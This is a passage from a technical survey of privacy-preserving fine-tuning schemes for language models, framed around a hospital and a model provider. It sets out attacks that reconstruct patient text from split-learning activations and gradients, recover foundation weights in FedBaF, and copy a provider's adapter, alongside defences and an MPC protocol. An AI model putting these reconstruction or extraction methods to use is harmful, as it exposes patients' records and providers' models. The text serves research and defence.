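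### What the trained layers reveal about the notes

The provider can subtract the original end layers from the trained ones to get the hospital's total update. Xiao and colleagues did not test whether this update reveals the training data. Gradient inversion would be difficult after a long training run, because the update mixes all the notes. DAGER, for example, uses gradients from the first two layers, which the hospital trains, but with OPT-1.3B it could handle at most about 2,000 tokens, or four notes of 512 tokens. The risk is greater in a federated version, where several hospitals return their layers after every round, because each update covers fewer notes.

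Membership inference is a more realistic threat. *Privacy in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, warns that attacks on fine-tuning data succeed much more often when the attacker can compare the fine-tuned model with the original. The provider has the original, so it can check whether the adapted version makes much smaller errors on a particular patient's note. Training the end layers with DP-SGD would limit this.

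A malicious provider could also tamper with the files it sends. Testing the model on ordinary text should expose MineGrad, but this test is less reliable in offsite-tuning because the hospital expects a weak model. The untuned emulator for OPT-6.7B scored zero on WebQuestions, so a bad score would not necessarily make the hospital suspicious.

### Using the adapted model without sending the notes

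After the provider inserts the trained layers, it runs the finished model, so the hospital has to send it every new note in readable form. Over time, the provider could see more patients' notes this way than the hospital used for training. Xiao and colleagues don't try to solve this problem, but refer readers to other private inference methods.

Shi, Ouyang and Wang propose a solution called offline GuardedTuning. The hospital trains with an emulator as before but keeps the trained end layers. To use the model, it runs a note through the first layers and sends the resulting activations to the provider. The provider runs them through the uncompressed middle layers and returns the result, which the hospital runs through the last layers.

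Activations can also reveal text, so the hospital trains its first layers to make them less informative. If $L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual loss, $\text{emb}(x)$ the embeddings of text $x$ and $\theta(x)$ the activations after the first layers, the new loss is

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \, \text{dCor}(\text{emb}(x), \theta(x)).$$

The distance correlation, dCor, is high when texts with similar embeddings also have similar activations. The penalty weight $\lambda$ was 5 in the experiments. The hospital also rounds most activations to 8 bits before sending them, which adds a little distortion and reduces traffic.

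Shi, Ouyang and Wang tried to reconstruct the text from the activations. They trained a program to reverse the model's first layers, using the versions of those layers that the server originally sent out. They scored the word overlap between the reconstructed and original texts from 0 to 100. Ordinary offsite-tuning scores 100 because the server receives the text itself. Activations without added protection scored 83–93. Offline GuardedTuning reduced the score to 21–30 for OPT-1.3B and 20–38 for OPT-6.7B. Its accuracy was at most 1.3 percentage points below that of offsite-tuning.

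These scores show resistance to one attack, and the method offers no formal guarantee. The tests used short questions, so they provide little evidence about long discharge summaries. For OPT-1.3B, traffic during fine-tuning fell from 3.5 to 2.6 gigabytes, probably because the hospital no longer returns its layers. That figure leaves out the activations that the hospital and the provider must exchange whenever the hospital uses the model. The provider's weights are no safer than before, since the hospital still receives an emulator. The provider also no longer gets the improved end layers.

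### PEMA: sending representations instead of layers

*PEMA* (Kim, Kim and Bak, 2023) does not use an emulator. The hospital sends text to the provider, which runs its full model and returns the final hidden representation for each position. The hospital stores these with the correct next tokens and trains a small module on the pairs. The only weights the hospital receives are those of the model's output head, the matrix that turns a representation into a score for each token in the vocabulary. When generating text, the hospital mixes the module's predictions with those of the provider's model, relying more on the module at the start of a sentence than towards the end.

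In an English-to-German translation test with a 1.3-billion-parameter version of OPT, PEMA scored 12.87 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. Offsite-tuning scored 7.65, below the untuned model's 9.55, so it failed the most basic of the three conditions. Training took 478 megabytes of memory with PEMA and 5,267 with offsite-tuning.

PEMA exposes far fewer of the provider's weights, but it doesn't keep the notes secret. The correct answers stay at the hospital, but the source texts (the discharge notes, if the task is to summarise them) go to the provider during both training and use. Kim and colleagues acknowledge the privacy problem during use and say that sharing the output head also puts the model's secrecy at risk.

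### FedPFT: keeping every layer but thinning it

*FedPFT* (Peng, Fan and colleagues, 2024) compresses the model within its layers instead of dropping whole ones. In BERT's ten middle layers, it keeps all the attention weights but only the 768 neurons with the largest weights out of the 3,072 in each feed-forward part. The clients train the attention weights in every layer, and the server copies the changes into the full model. The server also distils the full model into the compressed one before training and again every few rounds, to keep the compressed model's gradients close to the full model's.

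With 100 simulated clients, Peng and colleagues compared FedPFT with a federated version of offsite-tuning of the same size. On QNLI, a test of whether a passage answers a question, BERT reached 87.5% with FedPFT, 83.9% with offsite-tuning and 88.4% when clients had the full model. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the corresponding scores were 78.6%, 74.9% and 80.7%.

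This design is harder to justify for the provider, however. Every client receives an exact copy of the attention weights in all twelve layers, which make up about a third of the layers' weights. Clients also receive many of the feed-forward neurons. Peng and colleagues prove theorems about whether training converges, but none about secrecy. They also do not report how well the compressed model performs on its own after training, so a provider cannot tell whether clients would still need the original.

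### FedBaF: adding the foundation model on the server

Park, Pranav and colleagues (2024), in *FedBaF*, have the clients train a shared model that starts from random weights, and the server mixes the foundation model into it after each round. If $\bar{w}_{t+1}$ is the average of the clients' weights and $w_{\text{pre}}$ the foundation model's weights, the next shared model is

$$w_{t+1} = \frac{\bar{w}_{t+1} + a_t\, w_{\text{pre}}}{1 + a_t}.$$

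The server uses a secret random number to set $a_t$ each round. $a_t$ lies between 1 and 2 in the first round and shrinks as training proceeds. In the layers that both models share, the foundation model therefore makes up one-half to two-thirds of the first aggregated model the clients receive. In tests with small image and language models, FedBaF did better than both training from scratch and starting from the foundation model in 10 of 14 settings.

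Park and colleagues argue that the foundation model stays secret even if all the clients collude, but their argument fails after two rounds. Colluding clients know $\bar{w}_{t+1}$ and $w_{t+1}$, but not $a_t$, which changes every round. However, each round gives them an equation for every weight in the model and adds only one unknown number, $a_t$.

Suppose the foundation model has two weights, 0.8 and −0.4. In one round, the clients' average is (0.2, 0.1), the secret $a_t$ is 1.5, and the server sends back (0.56, −0.20). In the next, the average is (0.5, −0.1), $a_t$ is 1, and the server sends back (0.65, −0.25). Let $s$ and $r$ stand for $1/a_t$ in the two rounds. Solving the mixing formula for $w_{\text{pre}}$ in each round and setting the results equal gives

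$$0.56 + 0.36s = 0.65 + 0.15r, \qquad -0.20 - 0.30s = -0.25 - 0.15r.$$

The solution is $s = 2/3$ and $r = 1$, which gives foundation weights of $0.56 + 0.36 \times 2/3 = 0.8$ and $-0.20 - 0.30 \times 2/3 = -0.4$. With millions of weights, the clients would have far more equations than they need.

A hospital that is the provider's only client could do this without accomplices, because its own weights are the average. In a larger federation with secure aggregation, a single hospital would not know the average and could not solve the equations this way. FedBaF also protects any part of the foundation model that has no counterpart in the shared model, because the server never mixes it in. If the foundation model is much larger than the shared model, the provider would therefore reveal only a small fraction of its weights, but the clients would benefit from only that fraction.

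## Split learning: dividing the model between client and server

In split learning, the hospital trains with the provider's real middle layers instead of the emulator that imitates them in offsite-tuning. These layers stay on the provider's computers. The hospital runs the first few layers itself and sends the resulting activations to the provider, which runs the middle layers. This exposes less of the provider's model than an emulator does. But the provider receives detailed activations for every note, and even a semi-honest provider can turn most of them back into text.

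### One training step

*A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to divide a model. In a two-part split, the client holds only the first layers and sends the provider the labels (the correct answers) along with the activations. This exposes the client's text if the model is learning to predict the next token, because the labels are the text itself, shifted by one position. In a three-part split, the client also holds the last layers and keeps the labels.

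Suppose the provider's model is LLaMA-2 7B, which has 32 blocks of layers. The hospital holds the first six and the last five, and the provider holds the 21 in between. One of the hospital's notes contains the sentence "Patient denies chest pain", with each word as one token. A training step then goes as follows:

1. The hospital looks up the four embeddings and runs them through the first six blocks. It sends the provider the result, a list of 4,096 numbers for each token.
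2. The provider runs these lists through its 21 blocks and returns four new lists of the same length.
3. The hospital runs the new lists through the last five blocks, which predict the next token at each position. The correct prediction after "Patient" is "denies", and after "denies" it is "chest". The hospital computes the loss.
4. The hospital works backwards through the last five blocks, adjusts them, and sends the provider the gradient of the loss with respect to the lists from step 2.
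5. The provider carries this gradient back through its own blocks, which it may also adjust, and returns the gradient with respect to the lists from step 1.
6. The hospital uses that gradient to adjust the first six blocks.

The provider never receives the sentence, the correct next tokens or the loss. The hospital receives exact copies of 11 blocks, about a third of the model, but never the 21 in the middle.

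The design appeals to both sides because the split itself does not reduce accuracy. The calculation is the same as on a single machine. The hospital needs only enough computing power for 11 blocks, and it can use the finished model without sending its notes as text, which ordinary offsite-tuning does not allow. The main drawback is network traffic. A 512-token note produces about 2.1 million numbers at each cut, and a set of this size crosses the network four times per training step. At two bytes per number, that is about 17 megabytes each time the hospital trains on the note.

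### Why the pretrained model helps the attacker

*Unveiling the Vulnerability of Private Fine-Tuning in Split-Based Frameworks* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows how a semi-honest server can reconstruct the client's text. The attack, BiSR, assumes that the server knows the original weights of the first and last layers but not how the client has since changed them. This assumption is realistic because the provider supplied those layers.

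The attack works because fine-tuning changes a language model so little that the original weights remain a good approximation of the new ones, which Qin and colleagues call the "not-too-far" property. Suppose the original first layers turn "denies" into (2.0, 1.0) and "reports" into (0.5, 3.0), while the hospital's fine-tuned layers turn "denies" into (2.1, 0.9). The provider has never seen this last pair, but it is far closer to the original result for "denies" than to the one for "reports".

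Qin and colleagues tested whether training the client's layers before split training would weaken the attack. They trained those layers on computer code for up to 24,000 steps, and the attack worked about as well as before. Its ROUGE-L score, which measures how much of the original text the reconstruction contains in the right order, was 93 out of 100 without the extra training and 95 after all 24,000 steps. The client used LoRA, which limits how far the weights can move. But the attack also scored 96 against Vicuna, a separately fine-tuned version of LLaMA-2, when the server had only LLaMA-2's original weights.

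### Three ways to recover the text

BiSR begins with learned inversion. The server runs its own texts through the original first layers and trains a small neural network, the decoder, to turn the activations back into text. It then applies the decoder to the hospital's activations. This is fast, but the result depends on how closely the server's texts resemble the hospital's. A decoder that Qin and colleagues trained on news articles scored 96 on encyclopaedia text but only 65 on code.

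The server then improves this first draft by gradient matching, using the gradient from step 4. Suppose there are only three possible tokens, the model gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second is correct. With the usual loss, the gradient with respect to the model's raw scores is (0.7, −0.8, 0.1), and the only negative entry marks the correct token. But the server receives this gradient only after it has passed back through the last five blocks, which mix its entries. The server therefore searches for labels that would produce a similar gradient in the original last blocks, much as early gradient inversion attacks searched for whole texts. The labels are the note's text, shifted, so the server can read the note once it has recovered them.

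The last stage, activation matching, uses the lists from step 1. If $f$ stands for the original first layers and $a$ for the activations the server received, the server looks for the embeddings

$$e^* = \arg\min_{e} \; D\big(f(e),\, a\big),$$

where $D$ measures the difference between two sets of activations. It starts from the embeddings of its current draft and finally replaces each improved embedding with the nearest real token.

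The table shows how well different combinations worked against LLaMA-2 on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks. EIA and TAG are earlier attacks that Qin and colleagues adapted to this setting.

| Attack | Recovery score |
|---|---|
| Activation matching alone (EIA) | 49 |
| Gradient matching alone (TAG) | 75 |
| Learned inversion alone | 81 |
| Learned inversion, then activation matching | 83 |
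| Learned inversion, then gradient matching | 88 |
| All three | 93 |

The methods compensate for each other's weaknesses. A search that starts from a random guess often gets stuck on a wrong answer, and the decoder gives it a better starting point. The decoder makes mistakes on unfamiliar kinds of text, and matching corrects many of them because it uses signals from the hospital's actual note.

Across five datasets, the full attack scored 93 to 100 against both LLaMA-2 and the smaller GPT-2 large, and 87 to 100 against ChatGLM3, which has 6 billion parameters. Qin and colleagues assign some of these scores to different datasets in different tables, so the ranges are more reliable than the individual results. The client trained on two texts at a time, which favours the attacker. Larger batches weakened both kinds of matching but not learned inversion, because the activations of each text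 arrive separately. Secure aggregation cannot hide these activations in a sum, as it does with updates, because the provider needs each text's activations to run its layers.

Names and dates were also easy to recover. Qin and colleagues scored the decoder only on such details in news articles. It scored 96 when the names and dates in its training articles were replaced with other names and dates, but 74 when they were replaced with labels such as "person". De-identified notes with invented names would therefore help a provider recover these details more than notes with the names blanked out.

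### Attacks on the finished model and by dishonest servers

Gradient matching works only during training, but the activations also leak data when the hospital uses the finished model. Gu, Ye and Liu (2026), in *From Prompts to Responses*, reconstructed both the client's prompts and the model's answers without any gradients. Their attack drafts the answer by running the output of the middle layers through the original last layers. It drafts the prompt with a decoder trained on only 50 texts and then refines the whole text by activation matching, one stretch at a time. On a medical dataset, it scored 0.80 to 0.90 out of 1 against three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, while a gradient-free version of BiSR scored 0.55 to 0.85.

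Theory also gives a reason to expect such leaks. *What Does the Server See?* (2026) cites a proof that, in almost all language models, different texts always produce different activations. Exact activations therefore contain enough information to identify the text, although finding it may take a long search.

A malicious server can make the search easier. Liu and colleagues describe an attack called feature-space hijacking, in which the server returns forged gradients in step 5. These train the client's first layers to produce activations that the server can readily decode. The client can check for this by occasionally training on random labels and comparing the gradients it gets back. But in a later attack, SplitSpy, the server recognises most of these test batches by their high error and returns genuine gradients for them. These attacks were developed on conventional models, so their success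 against language models is less certain.

### SAP: adding noise and moving the cut

*A Split-and-Privatize Framework for Large Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes adding noise to what the client sends. In the basic version of SAP, the paper's system, the hospital holds only the embedding layer. It adds random noise to each token's embedding, replaces the result with the nearest real token's embedding, and sends that to the provider. "Denies" might become "refuses" or, with more noise, an unrelated word.

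This gives a formal guarantee called $d_\chi$-privacy, a weaker relative of differential privacy. For any two tokens $u$ and $v$ and any result $r$,

$$\Pr[M(u) = r] \;\le\; e^{\eta\, d(u, v)}\,\Pr[M(v) = r],$$

where $d$ is the distance between their embeddings and a smaller $\eta$ means more noise. The closer two words are, the harder it is for the provider to tell which of them was in the note. With $\eta = 50$, a result can be up to 150 times as likely for one of two tokens that are 0.1 apart, but $e^{50}$ times as likely if they are 1 apart, which is no protection at all. The factors also multiply over all the tokens in a note.

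Shen and colleagues tested SAP on RoBERTa-large, a model with 24 blocks, using film reviews. They measured privacy as the share of tokens that an attacker failed to recover. Ordinary fine-tuning on one machine reached 95.9% accuracy.

| Layers the client holds | Noise | Tokens not recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings only | $\eta = 50$ | 35.5% | 88.2% |
| Embeddings and 6 blocks | None | 59.2% | 95.5% |
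| Embeddings and 6 blocks | $\eta = 40$ | 62.0% | 94.8% |
| Embeddings and 6 blocks | $\eta = 25$ | 70.1% | 86.1% |
| Embeddings and 8 blocks | None | 77.1% | 95.2% |
| Embeddings and 8 blocks | $\eta = 25$ | 84.8% | 83.9% |

When the client held only the embedding layer and no noise was added, the attacker could recover every token. The abstract reports a 62% gain in privacy for a 1% loss of accuracy, which corresponds to six blocks with $\eta = 40$. Almost all of that gain came from the deeper cut, and the noise added less than three percentage points. Moving from six blocks to eight without noise protected more tokens and reduced accuracy less.

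However, a deeper cut has no formal guarantee, and it gives the client more of the provider's weights. It also works much better against some attacks than others. When Qin and colleagues moved the cut deeper into LLaMA-2, EIA's score fell from over 60 to about 20, but the score for learned inversion fell only slightly. Shen and colleagues tested their deeper cuts with a search-based attack, not a learned decoder.

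SAP has other weaknesses for a hospital. To preserve accuracy, Shen and colleagues add less noise to the tokens that best distinguish one class from another. On financial news, this reduced the accuracy loss from 6.2 to 3.7 percentage points with almost no change in measured privacy. In patient notes, though, the words that best predict a diagnosis are also likely to reveal it. Training the embedding layer is also risky, because the provider then receives a new noisy copy of each text in every pass. With $\eta = 50$, training this layer raised the share of recovered tokens from 64.5% to 92.5%.

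SAP also exposes the labels, because the provider runs the last layers and the hospital sends back the gradient with respect to the raw scores. With the usual loss, the only negative entry in this gradient corresponds to the correct class, for example the patient's diagnostic code. The provider's assets are not fully safe either, since the hospital may be able to copy the adapter that the provider trains.

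### How noise and decorrelation held up against BiSR

Qin and colleagues also tested BiSR against three defences: noise on the embeddings, noise on the activations, and NoPeek, which uses the same kind of correlation penalty as GuardedTuning. The table gives the best score of any attack they tried and the model's perplexity after training. Without a defence, LLaMA-2 had a perplexity of about 16, and BiSR scored 96.

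| Defence | Model | Recovery score, weakest to strongest setting | Perplexity, weakest to strongest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on embeddings | LLaMA-2 | 91 to 72 | 32 to 139 |
| Noise on activations | LLaMA-2 | 76 to 61 | 32 to 269 |
| NoPeek | GPT-2 large | 81 to 55 | 5 to 93 |

All three defences ruined the model before they stopped the attack. One reason is that the server can train its decoder on noisy activations. BiSR combines several decoders, each trained for a different noise level, with a network that weights their outputs. At one of the stronger settings for embedding noise, this raised learned inversion's score from 42 to 68. Another reason is that noise in step 1 does little to hide the labels in step 4. The server calculates the input to the last layers itself, noise included, so it can still match the gradient.

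Both kinds of noise come with a formal guarantee, but it can be too weak to matter. By Qin and colleagues' definitions, even the strongest noise on activations had an $\epsilon$ of 8,000, which allows a result to become up to $e^{8000}$ times more likely. NoPeek has no formal guarantee.

### Moving the client's layers away from the original

DualGuard, a more recent defence, targets the not-too-far property. *CommuteProp* (2026) explains that the client first connects its first and last layers through a small temporary network and trains them locally, which moves them away from their original weights. The client then freezes the first layers and begins split training, with a penalty that discourages the last layers from moving back. Gu and colleagues argue that this is not enough, because the provider's much larger middle section can still pull the last layers back towards their original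 weights. They propose keeping the real middle layers in the local stage and limiting how much information the activations carry about the input. They support this version with experiments but do not prove that reconstruction is impossible.

### PrivPair: a secret disguise for the activations

In *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider several clients that train together. In each round, the server averages the clients' first and last layers, so it knows their current weights and does not need the not-too-far property. It can run the output of its middle layers through the current last layers and read the predicted text. To prevent this, noise has to be strong enough to spoil the predictions, but training also depends on them.

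PrivPair, a defence that Jin and colleagues proposed in September 2026, gives each client two small secret adapters. The first disguises the activations before the client sends them, and the second corrects what the provider returns. Suppose the provider's layers double a number and the client, a hospital, wants the result for 5. The hospital adds a secret 3 and sends 8. The provider returns 16, and the hospital subtracts 6, twice its secret number, to get 10. Real layers are more complex, so the second adapter has to learn an approximate correction.

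The client trains both adapters on public text. The first learns to make the provider's predictions wrong, and the second learns to restore the activations that the last layers need. During fine-tuning, the client calculates the changes to its own layers as if the adapters were absent. The client can therefore discard the adapters afterwards, and the provider has a complete model that works without them.

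The table shows results for Banking77, a set of customer requests to a bank that the model sorts into 77 categories. The recovery score here ignores word order.

| Defence | Llama 3.1 8B: BiSR score | Llama 3.1 8B: accuracy | Ministral 3 14B: BiSR score | Ministral 3 14B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 70.9% | 100 | 76.9% |
| Noise on embeddings | 96 | 62.4% | 95 | 72.5% |
| Noise on activations | 97 | 52.5% | 100 | 70.7% |
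| NoPeek | 97 | 0.0% | 89 | 72.7% |
| PrivPair | 8 | 66.4% | 12 | 75.1% |

Across four models and two classification tasks, PrivPair reduced accuracy by at most 4.5 percentage points, but it was less effective on longer texts. On mental health conversations, the closest of the three datasets to patient notes, BiSR still scored 11 to 27. Training took about 40% longer, mostly because of the initial adapter training.

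Jin and colleagues prove results about convergence, but none about privacy. Their attack results also depend on the assumption that the server has no examples of disguised activations whose text it knows, which is why they trained BiSR's decoder on ordinary activations. This assumption may not hold. The client does not have the middle layers, so to train its adapters as described, it must send the server both the ordinary and the disguised activations of the same public texts. A semi-honest server could decode the ordinary activations, or recognise the public dataset, and then train a new decoder on the disguised ones. Jin and colleagues did not test this attack.

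PrivPair also leaves the clients' weight updates unprotected. The server could apply gradient inversion to them, as in ordinary federated learning, so the hospitals would need secure aggregation or differential privacy as well.

Homomorphic encryption would hide the activations, with a guarantee that does not depend on which attacks researchers have tried. However, Liu and colleagues concluded in April 2026 that it still required too much computation and communication to be used for fine-tuning language models in this way.

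## Training under encryption so that neither side sees the other's asset

In split learning, the provider can often read the hospital's notes from the activations it receives. Cryptography can hide those activations, but in many protocols the hospital still gets a readable result from each training step, which can reveal the provider's model. In November, *VeilTune* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) showed that a client such as the hospital could copy a provider's adapter from what three earlier protocols reveal. It also proposed a protocol that reveals nothing to the client during training.

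This setting differs from the usual example only in that the large model is public. The provider's asset is a LoRA adapter for that model, perhaps one that assigns diagnostic codes. The provider wants to improve the adapter with the hospital's notes, but the hospital must not see the adapter, and the provider must not see the notes or their labels. Both parties are semi-honest.

### Copying an adapter from a single training step

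The first protocol they attacked is SAP, Shen and colleagues' split-learning system. In the version they tested, the client receives the adapted layers' output activations.

*PrivTuner with Homomorphic Encryption and LoRA* (Li, Yu and Zhao, 2024) describes PrivTuner, a system based on homomorphic encryption (HE). The provider runs the model and adapter on texts encrypted under the client's key. The client decrypts the logits, computes the loss and sends it back so that the provider can update the adapter. Li, Yu and Zhao argue that working out the model's weights from its predictions is computationally infeasible. They describe the adapter update only as standard fine-tuning, although the gradient also depends on activations that the provider holds in encrypted form.

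The third, *SecP-Tuning* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), uses secure multi-party computation (MPC). Two servers receive random shares of both the model and the client's texts. They run the model on the shares and return shares of the logits, which the client combines. The client then computes the loss and adjusts a prompt, a short series of trainable vectors that it adds to each text. It adjusts the prompt without gradients, by trying many candidates and moving towards those with a low loss. In the published protocol the client keeps the prompt, so there is no provider's adapter to steal. Xie and colleagues attacked an altered version in which the same search adjusts the provider's LoRA adapter.

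In all three cases, each value the client sees is the adapter's answer to an input that the client knows. The client can therefore create a new adapter of the same shape and train it to give the same answers:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{t} \lVert g(X_t; \theta) - o_t \rVert^2.$$

Here $X_t$ is the batch of texts in step $t$, $o_t$ is what the client saw from the protocol in that step, and $g(X_t; \theta)$ is the public model's output on that batch with adapter $\theta$.

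Xie and colleagues ran the attack on RoBERTa-large. The tasks were judging film reviews (SST-2) and business reviews (Yelp), sorting news articles (AG News), and deciding whether one sentence follows from another (RTE). The provider had already trained its adapter on 4,000 examples (1,905 for RTE), and the client had 16 examples per class. The table gives the percentage of test inputs on which the client's copy, obtained from a single training step, agreed with the provider's final adapter. The "own examples" rows are for a model that the client trained alone, without any protocol.

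| What the client learned from | SST-2 | Yelp | AG News | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own examples (compared with the SAP and PrivTuner adapter) | 90.6 | 92.2 | 89.8 | 72.4 |
| SAP: activations | 99.2 | 99.5 | 98.6 | 93.0 |
| PrivTuner: logits | 93.2 | 93.8 | 90.0 | 66.7 |
| PrivTuner: logits, with public sentences added | 97.8 | 98.3 | 95.3 | 87.8 |
| Own examples (compared with the SecP-Tuning adapter) | 88.1 | 90.2 | 89.8 | 72.0 |
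| SecP-Tuning: logits | 91.0 | 92.0 | 89.7 | 69.1 |
| SecP-Tuning: logits, with public sentences added | 94.3 | 94.7 | 93.9 | 82.9 |

The abstract's headline figures are 99.2% agreement from the activations of one batch of 32 texts and about 94% from logits. These figures exaggerate the extent of the theft, because two fairly accurate classifiers will agree about most film reviews anyway. The client's own model already agreed with the provider's adapter on 90.6% of them. Using activations reduced the disagreement from 9.4% of reviews to 0.8%, which is still a large improvement, but using logits reduced it only from 11.9% to 5.7%.

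RTE is the most informative task because the client could not do it well alone. The client's own model was 65.1% accurate and agreed with the provider's adapter on 72.4% of inputs. The copy made from activations was 74.8% accurate, close to the provider's 76.8%. The copy therefore gave the client most of what the provider had learned from its much larger training set.

The client learned little from the logits unless it added 512 public sentences to each batch of 32. On RTE, a client that used only the logits of its own texts got a worse match than if it had ignored the logits. The protocol allows the client to add sentences because each party may choose its own inputs, and the provider cannot read the added sentences. The provider can still count them, so limiting the batch size would at least slow the attack.

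This is consistent with the protocols' security proofs, which show that a party learns nothing beyond what the protocol is meant to give it. The client is meant to receive the logits. MPC has the same limit. If two parties use it to compute the sum of their private numbers, each can subtract its own number from the result to find the other's.

Xie and colleagues conclude that, during training, a protocol must never show the client any value that depends on the adapter. This rules out showing gradients, the optimiser's running averages, activations and logits. Showing them only occasionally would not help, since one step was enough for the attack.

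### VeilTune's training step

The adapter sits in the last eight of RoBERTa-large's 24 blocks. Training proceeds as follows:

1. The hospital runs its texts through the first 16 blocks on its own computers. These blocks are public and contain no part of the adapter.
2. The hospital splits the resulting activations and its labels into random shares, one for each party, and the provider does the same with its adapter.
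3. The two parties run the last eight blocks on the shares. Each ends up with a share of the logits, which neither can read.
4. They compute the gradient for every adapter weight, again on shares.
5. They use the Adam optimiser to update the shares of the adapter, then start on the next batch.
6. After the last batch, the hospital sends the provider its share of the adapter. Only the provider can then read the result.

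Multiplying a secret number by a public weight takes no communication between the parties. In the earlier MPC example, the hospital's number, 12, had the shares 47 and 65, modulo 100. To multiply it by a public weight of 3, each party triples its own share. Modulo 100, the results are 41 and 95, which add up to 36.

Multiplying two secret numbers is harder, for example an activation of 12 and an adapter weight of 8. It requires help from a third party, the dealer, which has chosen two random numbers, say 5 and 2, and given each party a share of both and of their product, 10. The parties reveal the differences 12 − 5 = 7 and 8 − 2 = 6. These tell them nothing, because neither party knows the 5 or the 2. They can now calculate

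$$10 + 7 \times 2 + 6 \times 5 + 7 \times 6 = 96,$$

which is 12 × 8. Each party does its part of the sum with its shares of 10, 2 and 5, so the answer also stays split between them.

Matrix multiplication accounts for only 9% of the communication in a training step built from standard MPC operations. Nearly all the rest comes from functions that involve comparisons, exponentials or divisions: softmax (which sets the attention weights), the GELU activation function and layer normalisation.

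### Token packing

Ordinary training software pads every text in a batch to the length of the longest. Padding adds little overhead on a normal GPU, but under MPC every extra position adds communication. If three texts have 4, 9 and 5 tokens, padding gives 27 positions for 18 real tokens. VeilTune joins the real tokens into one sequence and separates them by text only for attention, the one operation that mixes tokens. On SST-2, this reduced the communication of a training step, excluding the optimiser, from 42.0 to 22.6 gigabytes.

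Classification also uses the model's output at only one position. The client adds a phrase such as "It was [MASK]" to each text, and the model's score for a particular word at the masked position is used as the score for a class. In the last block, VeilTune therefore computes the full output only for that position, which saves a further 11%.

Both savings require the provider to know the length of each text and the position of the mask. A hospital that considers the length of a note sensitive can pad its notes to a fixed length, which increases communication.

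### Functions that stay accurate during training

MPC frameworks replace functions such as $1/\sqrt{v}$ with approximations that work only for a limited range of inputs, here from about 0.1 to 100. Fine-tuning often produces inputs outside this range. Some values in layer normalisation are above 100, and almost all of Adam's averages of squared gradients are below 0.1.

VeilTune scales each input into a small range, applies an approximation that is accurate there, and then corrects for the scaling. To find $1/\sqrt{200}$, for instance, it writes 200 as 0.78125 × 256. The approximation gives $1/\sqrt{0.78125} \approx 1.131$, and dividing by 16, the square root of 256, gives 0.0707. For the exponentials in softmax, it divides the input by 128, applies a polynomial and squares the result seven times. For GELU, it uses a polynomial only between −4 and 4, because outside that range GELU almost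 equals $\max(0, x)$.

VeilTune's approximations save 6 gigabytes per step. More importantly, they reduce the error in the gradient to 0.54%, whereas the standard approximations produced an error 800 million times the size of the gradient.

### Skipping corrupted steps

MPC stores fractions as whole numbers with a fixed number of binary places. Each multiplication doubles the number of places, so the parties must shorten the result. They can do this quickly by each shortening their own share, but this occasionally fails and produces an enormous error. For a product of size $x$, the probability of failure is about $|x| \times 2^{-31}$. This is tiny for one product, but a training step involves millions of them.

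Exact methods exist but add communication to every product. VeilTune accepts the failures and discards the damaged steps. They are easy to recognise, since a damaged gradient typically has entries around 10 million, while normal entries are around 1 or smaller. The parties compute a secret bit $o$, which is 1 if no entry exceeds 10 and 0 otherwise, and update each adapter weight $\theta$ by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + o\,(\theta' - \theta),$$

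where $\theta'$ is the proposed new value. If $o$ is 0, the weight does not change. Adam's running averages follow the same rule. Because the bit stays secret, neither party learns which steps counted.

VeilTune skips more steps when texts are longer. It skipped about 10% on SST-2, whose texts average 17 tokens, and half on Yelp, whose texts average 100. Skipping did little harm in the tests, whereas turning it off in an RTE run lowered accuracy from 65.7% to 52.7%, barely better than guessing. But if each token adds the same risk of a skip, only about 3% of steps would remain with 512-token discharge summaries. The hospital would then have to use smaller batches or accept the greater overhead of the exact method.

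### Accuracy and cost

The table compares VeilTune, the same training without encryption, and SecP-Tuning. Each task had 16 training examples per class. The fast network carried 3 gigabits per second with a delay of 0.8 milliseconds, and the slow one 200 megabits per second with a delay of 40 milliseconds.

| Task | Accuracy without encryption | Accuracy, VeilTune | Accuracy, SecP-Tuning | VeilTune's time, fast network | VeilTune's time, slow network | VeilTune's communication per party |
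|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 86.7% | 86.4% | 88.1% | 2.5 hours | 27.7 hours | 3.9 TB |
| AG News | 87.6% | 87.0% | 81.3% | 6.1 hours | 68.1 hours | 10.7 TB |
| RTE | 66.5% | 65.0% | 53.0% | 6.5 hours | 68.4 hours | 11.4 TB |
| Yelp | 92.0% | 90.3% | 85.2% | 11.8 hours | 126.2 hours | 20.5 TB |

VeilTune loses little accuracy. Its average is 5.3 points higher than SecP-Tuning's, mostly because it trains an adapter instead of a prompt. When Xie and colleagues trained their adapter with SecP-Tuning's search method, without encryption, it came within 1.5 points of ordinary training.

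Training under encryption takes much more time and network traffic. The SST-2 training set was 32 sentences, or about 540 tokens, roughly the length of one discharge summary. Training on it for 150 steps took 2.5 hours and transferred 3.9 terabytes, and the dealer's random numbers added about another terabyte. Parties willing to trust the hardware could avoid nearly all of this overhead by using a trusted execution environment.

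The paper's speed-ups look better than these absolute figures. On SST-2, VeilTune was 3.5 times as fast as SecP-Tuning, which took 8.8 hours and 14.2 terabytes, and 26 times as fast as full fine-tuning under MPC, which took 65.9 hours and 67.4 terabytes. But the figures for the two slower methods come from Luo and colleagues, who used their own hardware. On AG News, VeilTune was only 1.7 times as fast as SecP-Tuning. The protocols also protect different things. SecP-Tuning keeps the whole model secret and runs all 24 blocks under MPC, while VeilTune treats the base model as public and runs only eight.

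Luo and colleagues report headline figures of 12 times the speed of full fine-tuning and one-seventeenth of the communication for SecP-Tuning. But those ratios are for a single iteration on 512-token texts, which took SecP-Tuning 55 seconds and full fine-tuning nearly 11 minutes. Over their whole SST-2 run, SecP-Tuning was 7.5 times as fast and needed about a fifth of the communication.

### Where VeilTune's protection ends

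VeilTune would be less useful to a provider with a proprietary language model. The hospital could no longer run the first 16 blocks alone, because it would need those blocks' weights. The parties would have to split the base weights into shares as well, and every multiplication by a weight would require communication and the dealer's help. The largest model Xie and colleagues tested was RoBERTa-large, which has about 350 million parameters, and they cut all texts to at most 128 tokens.

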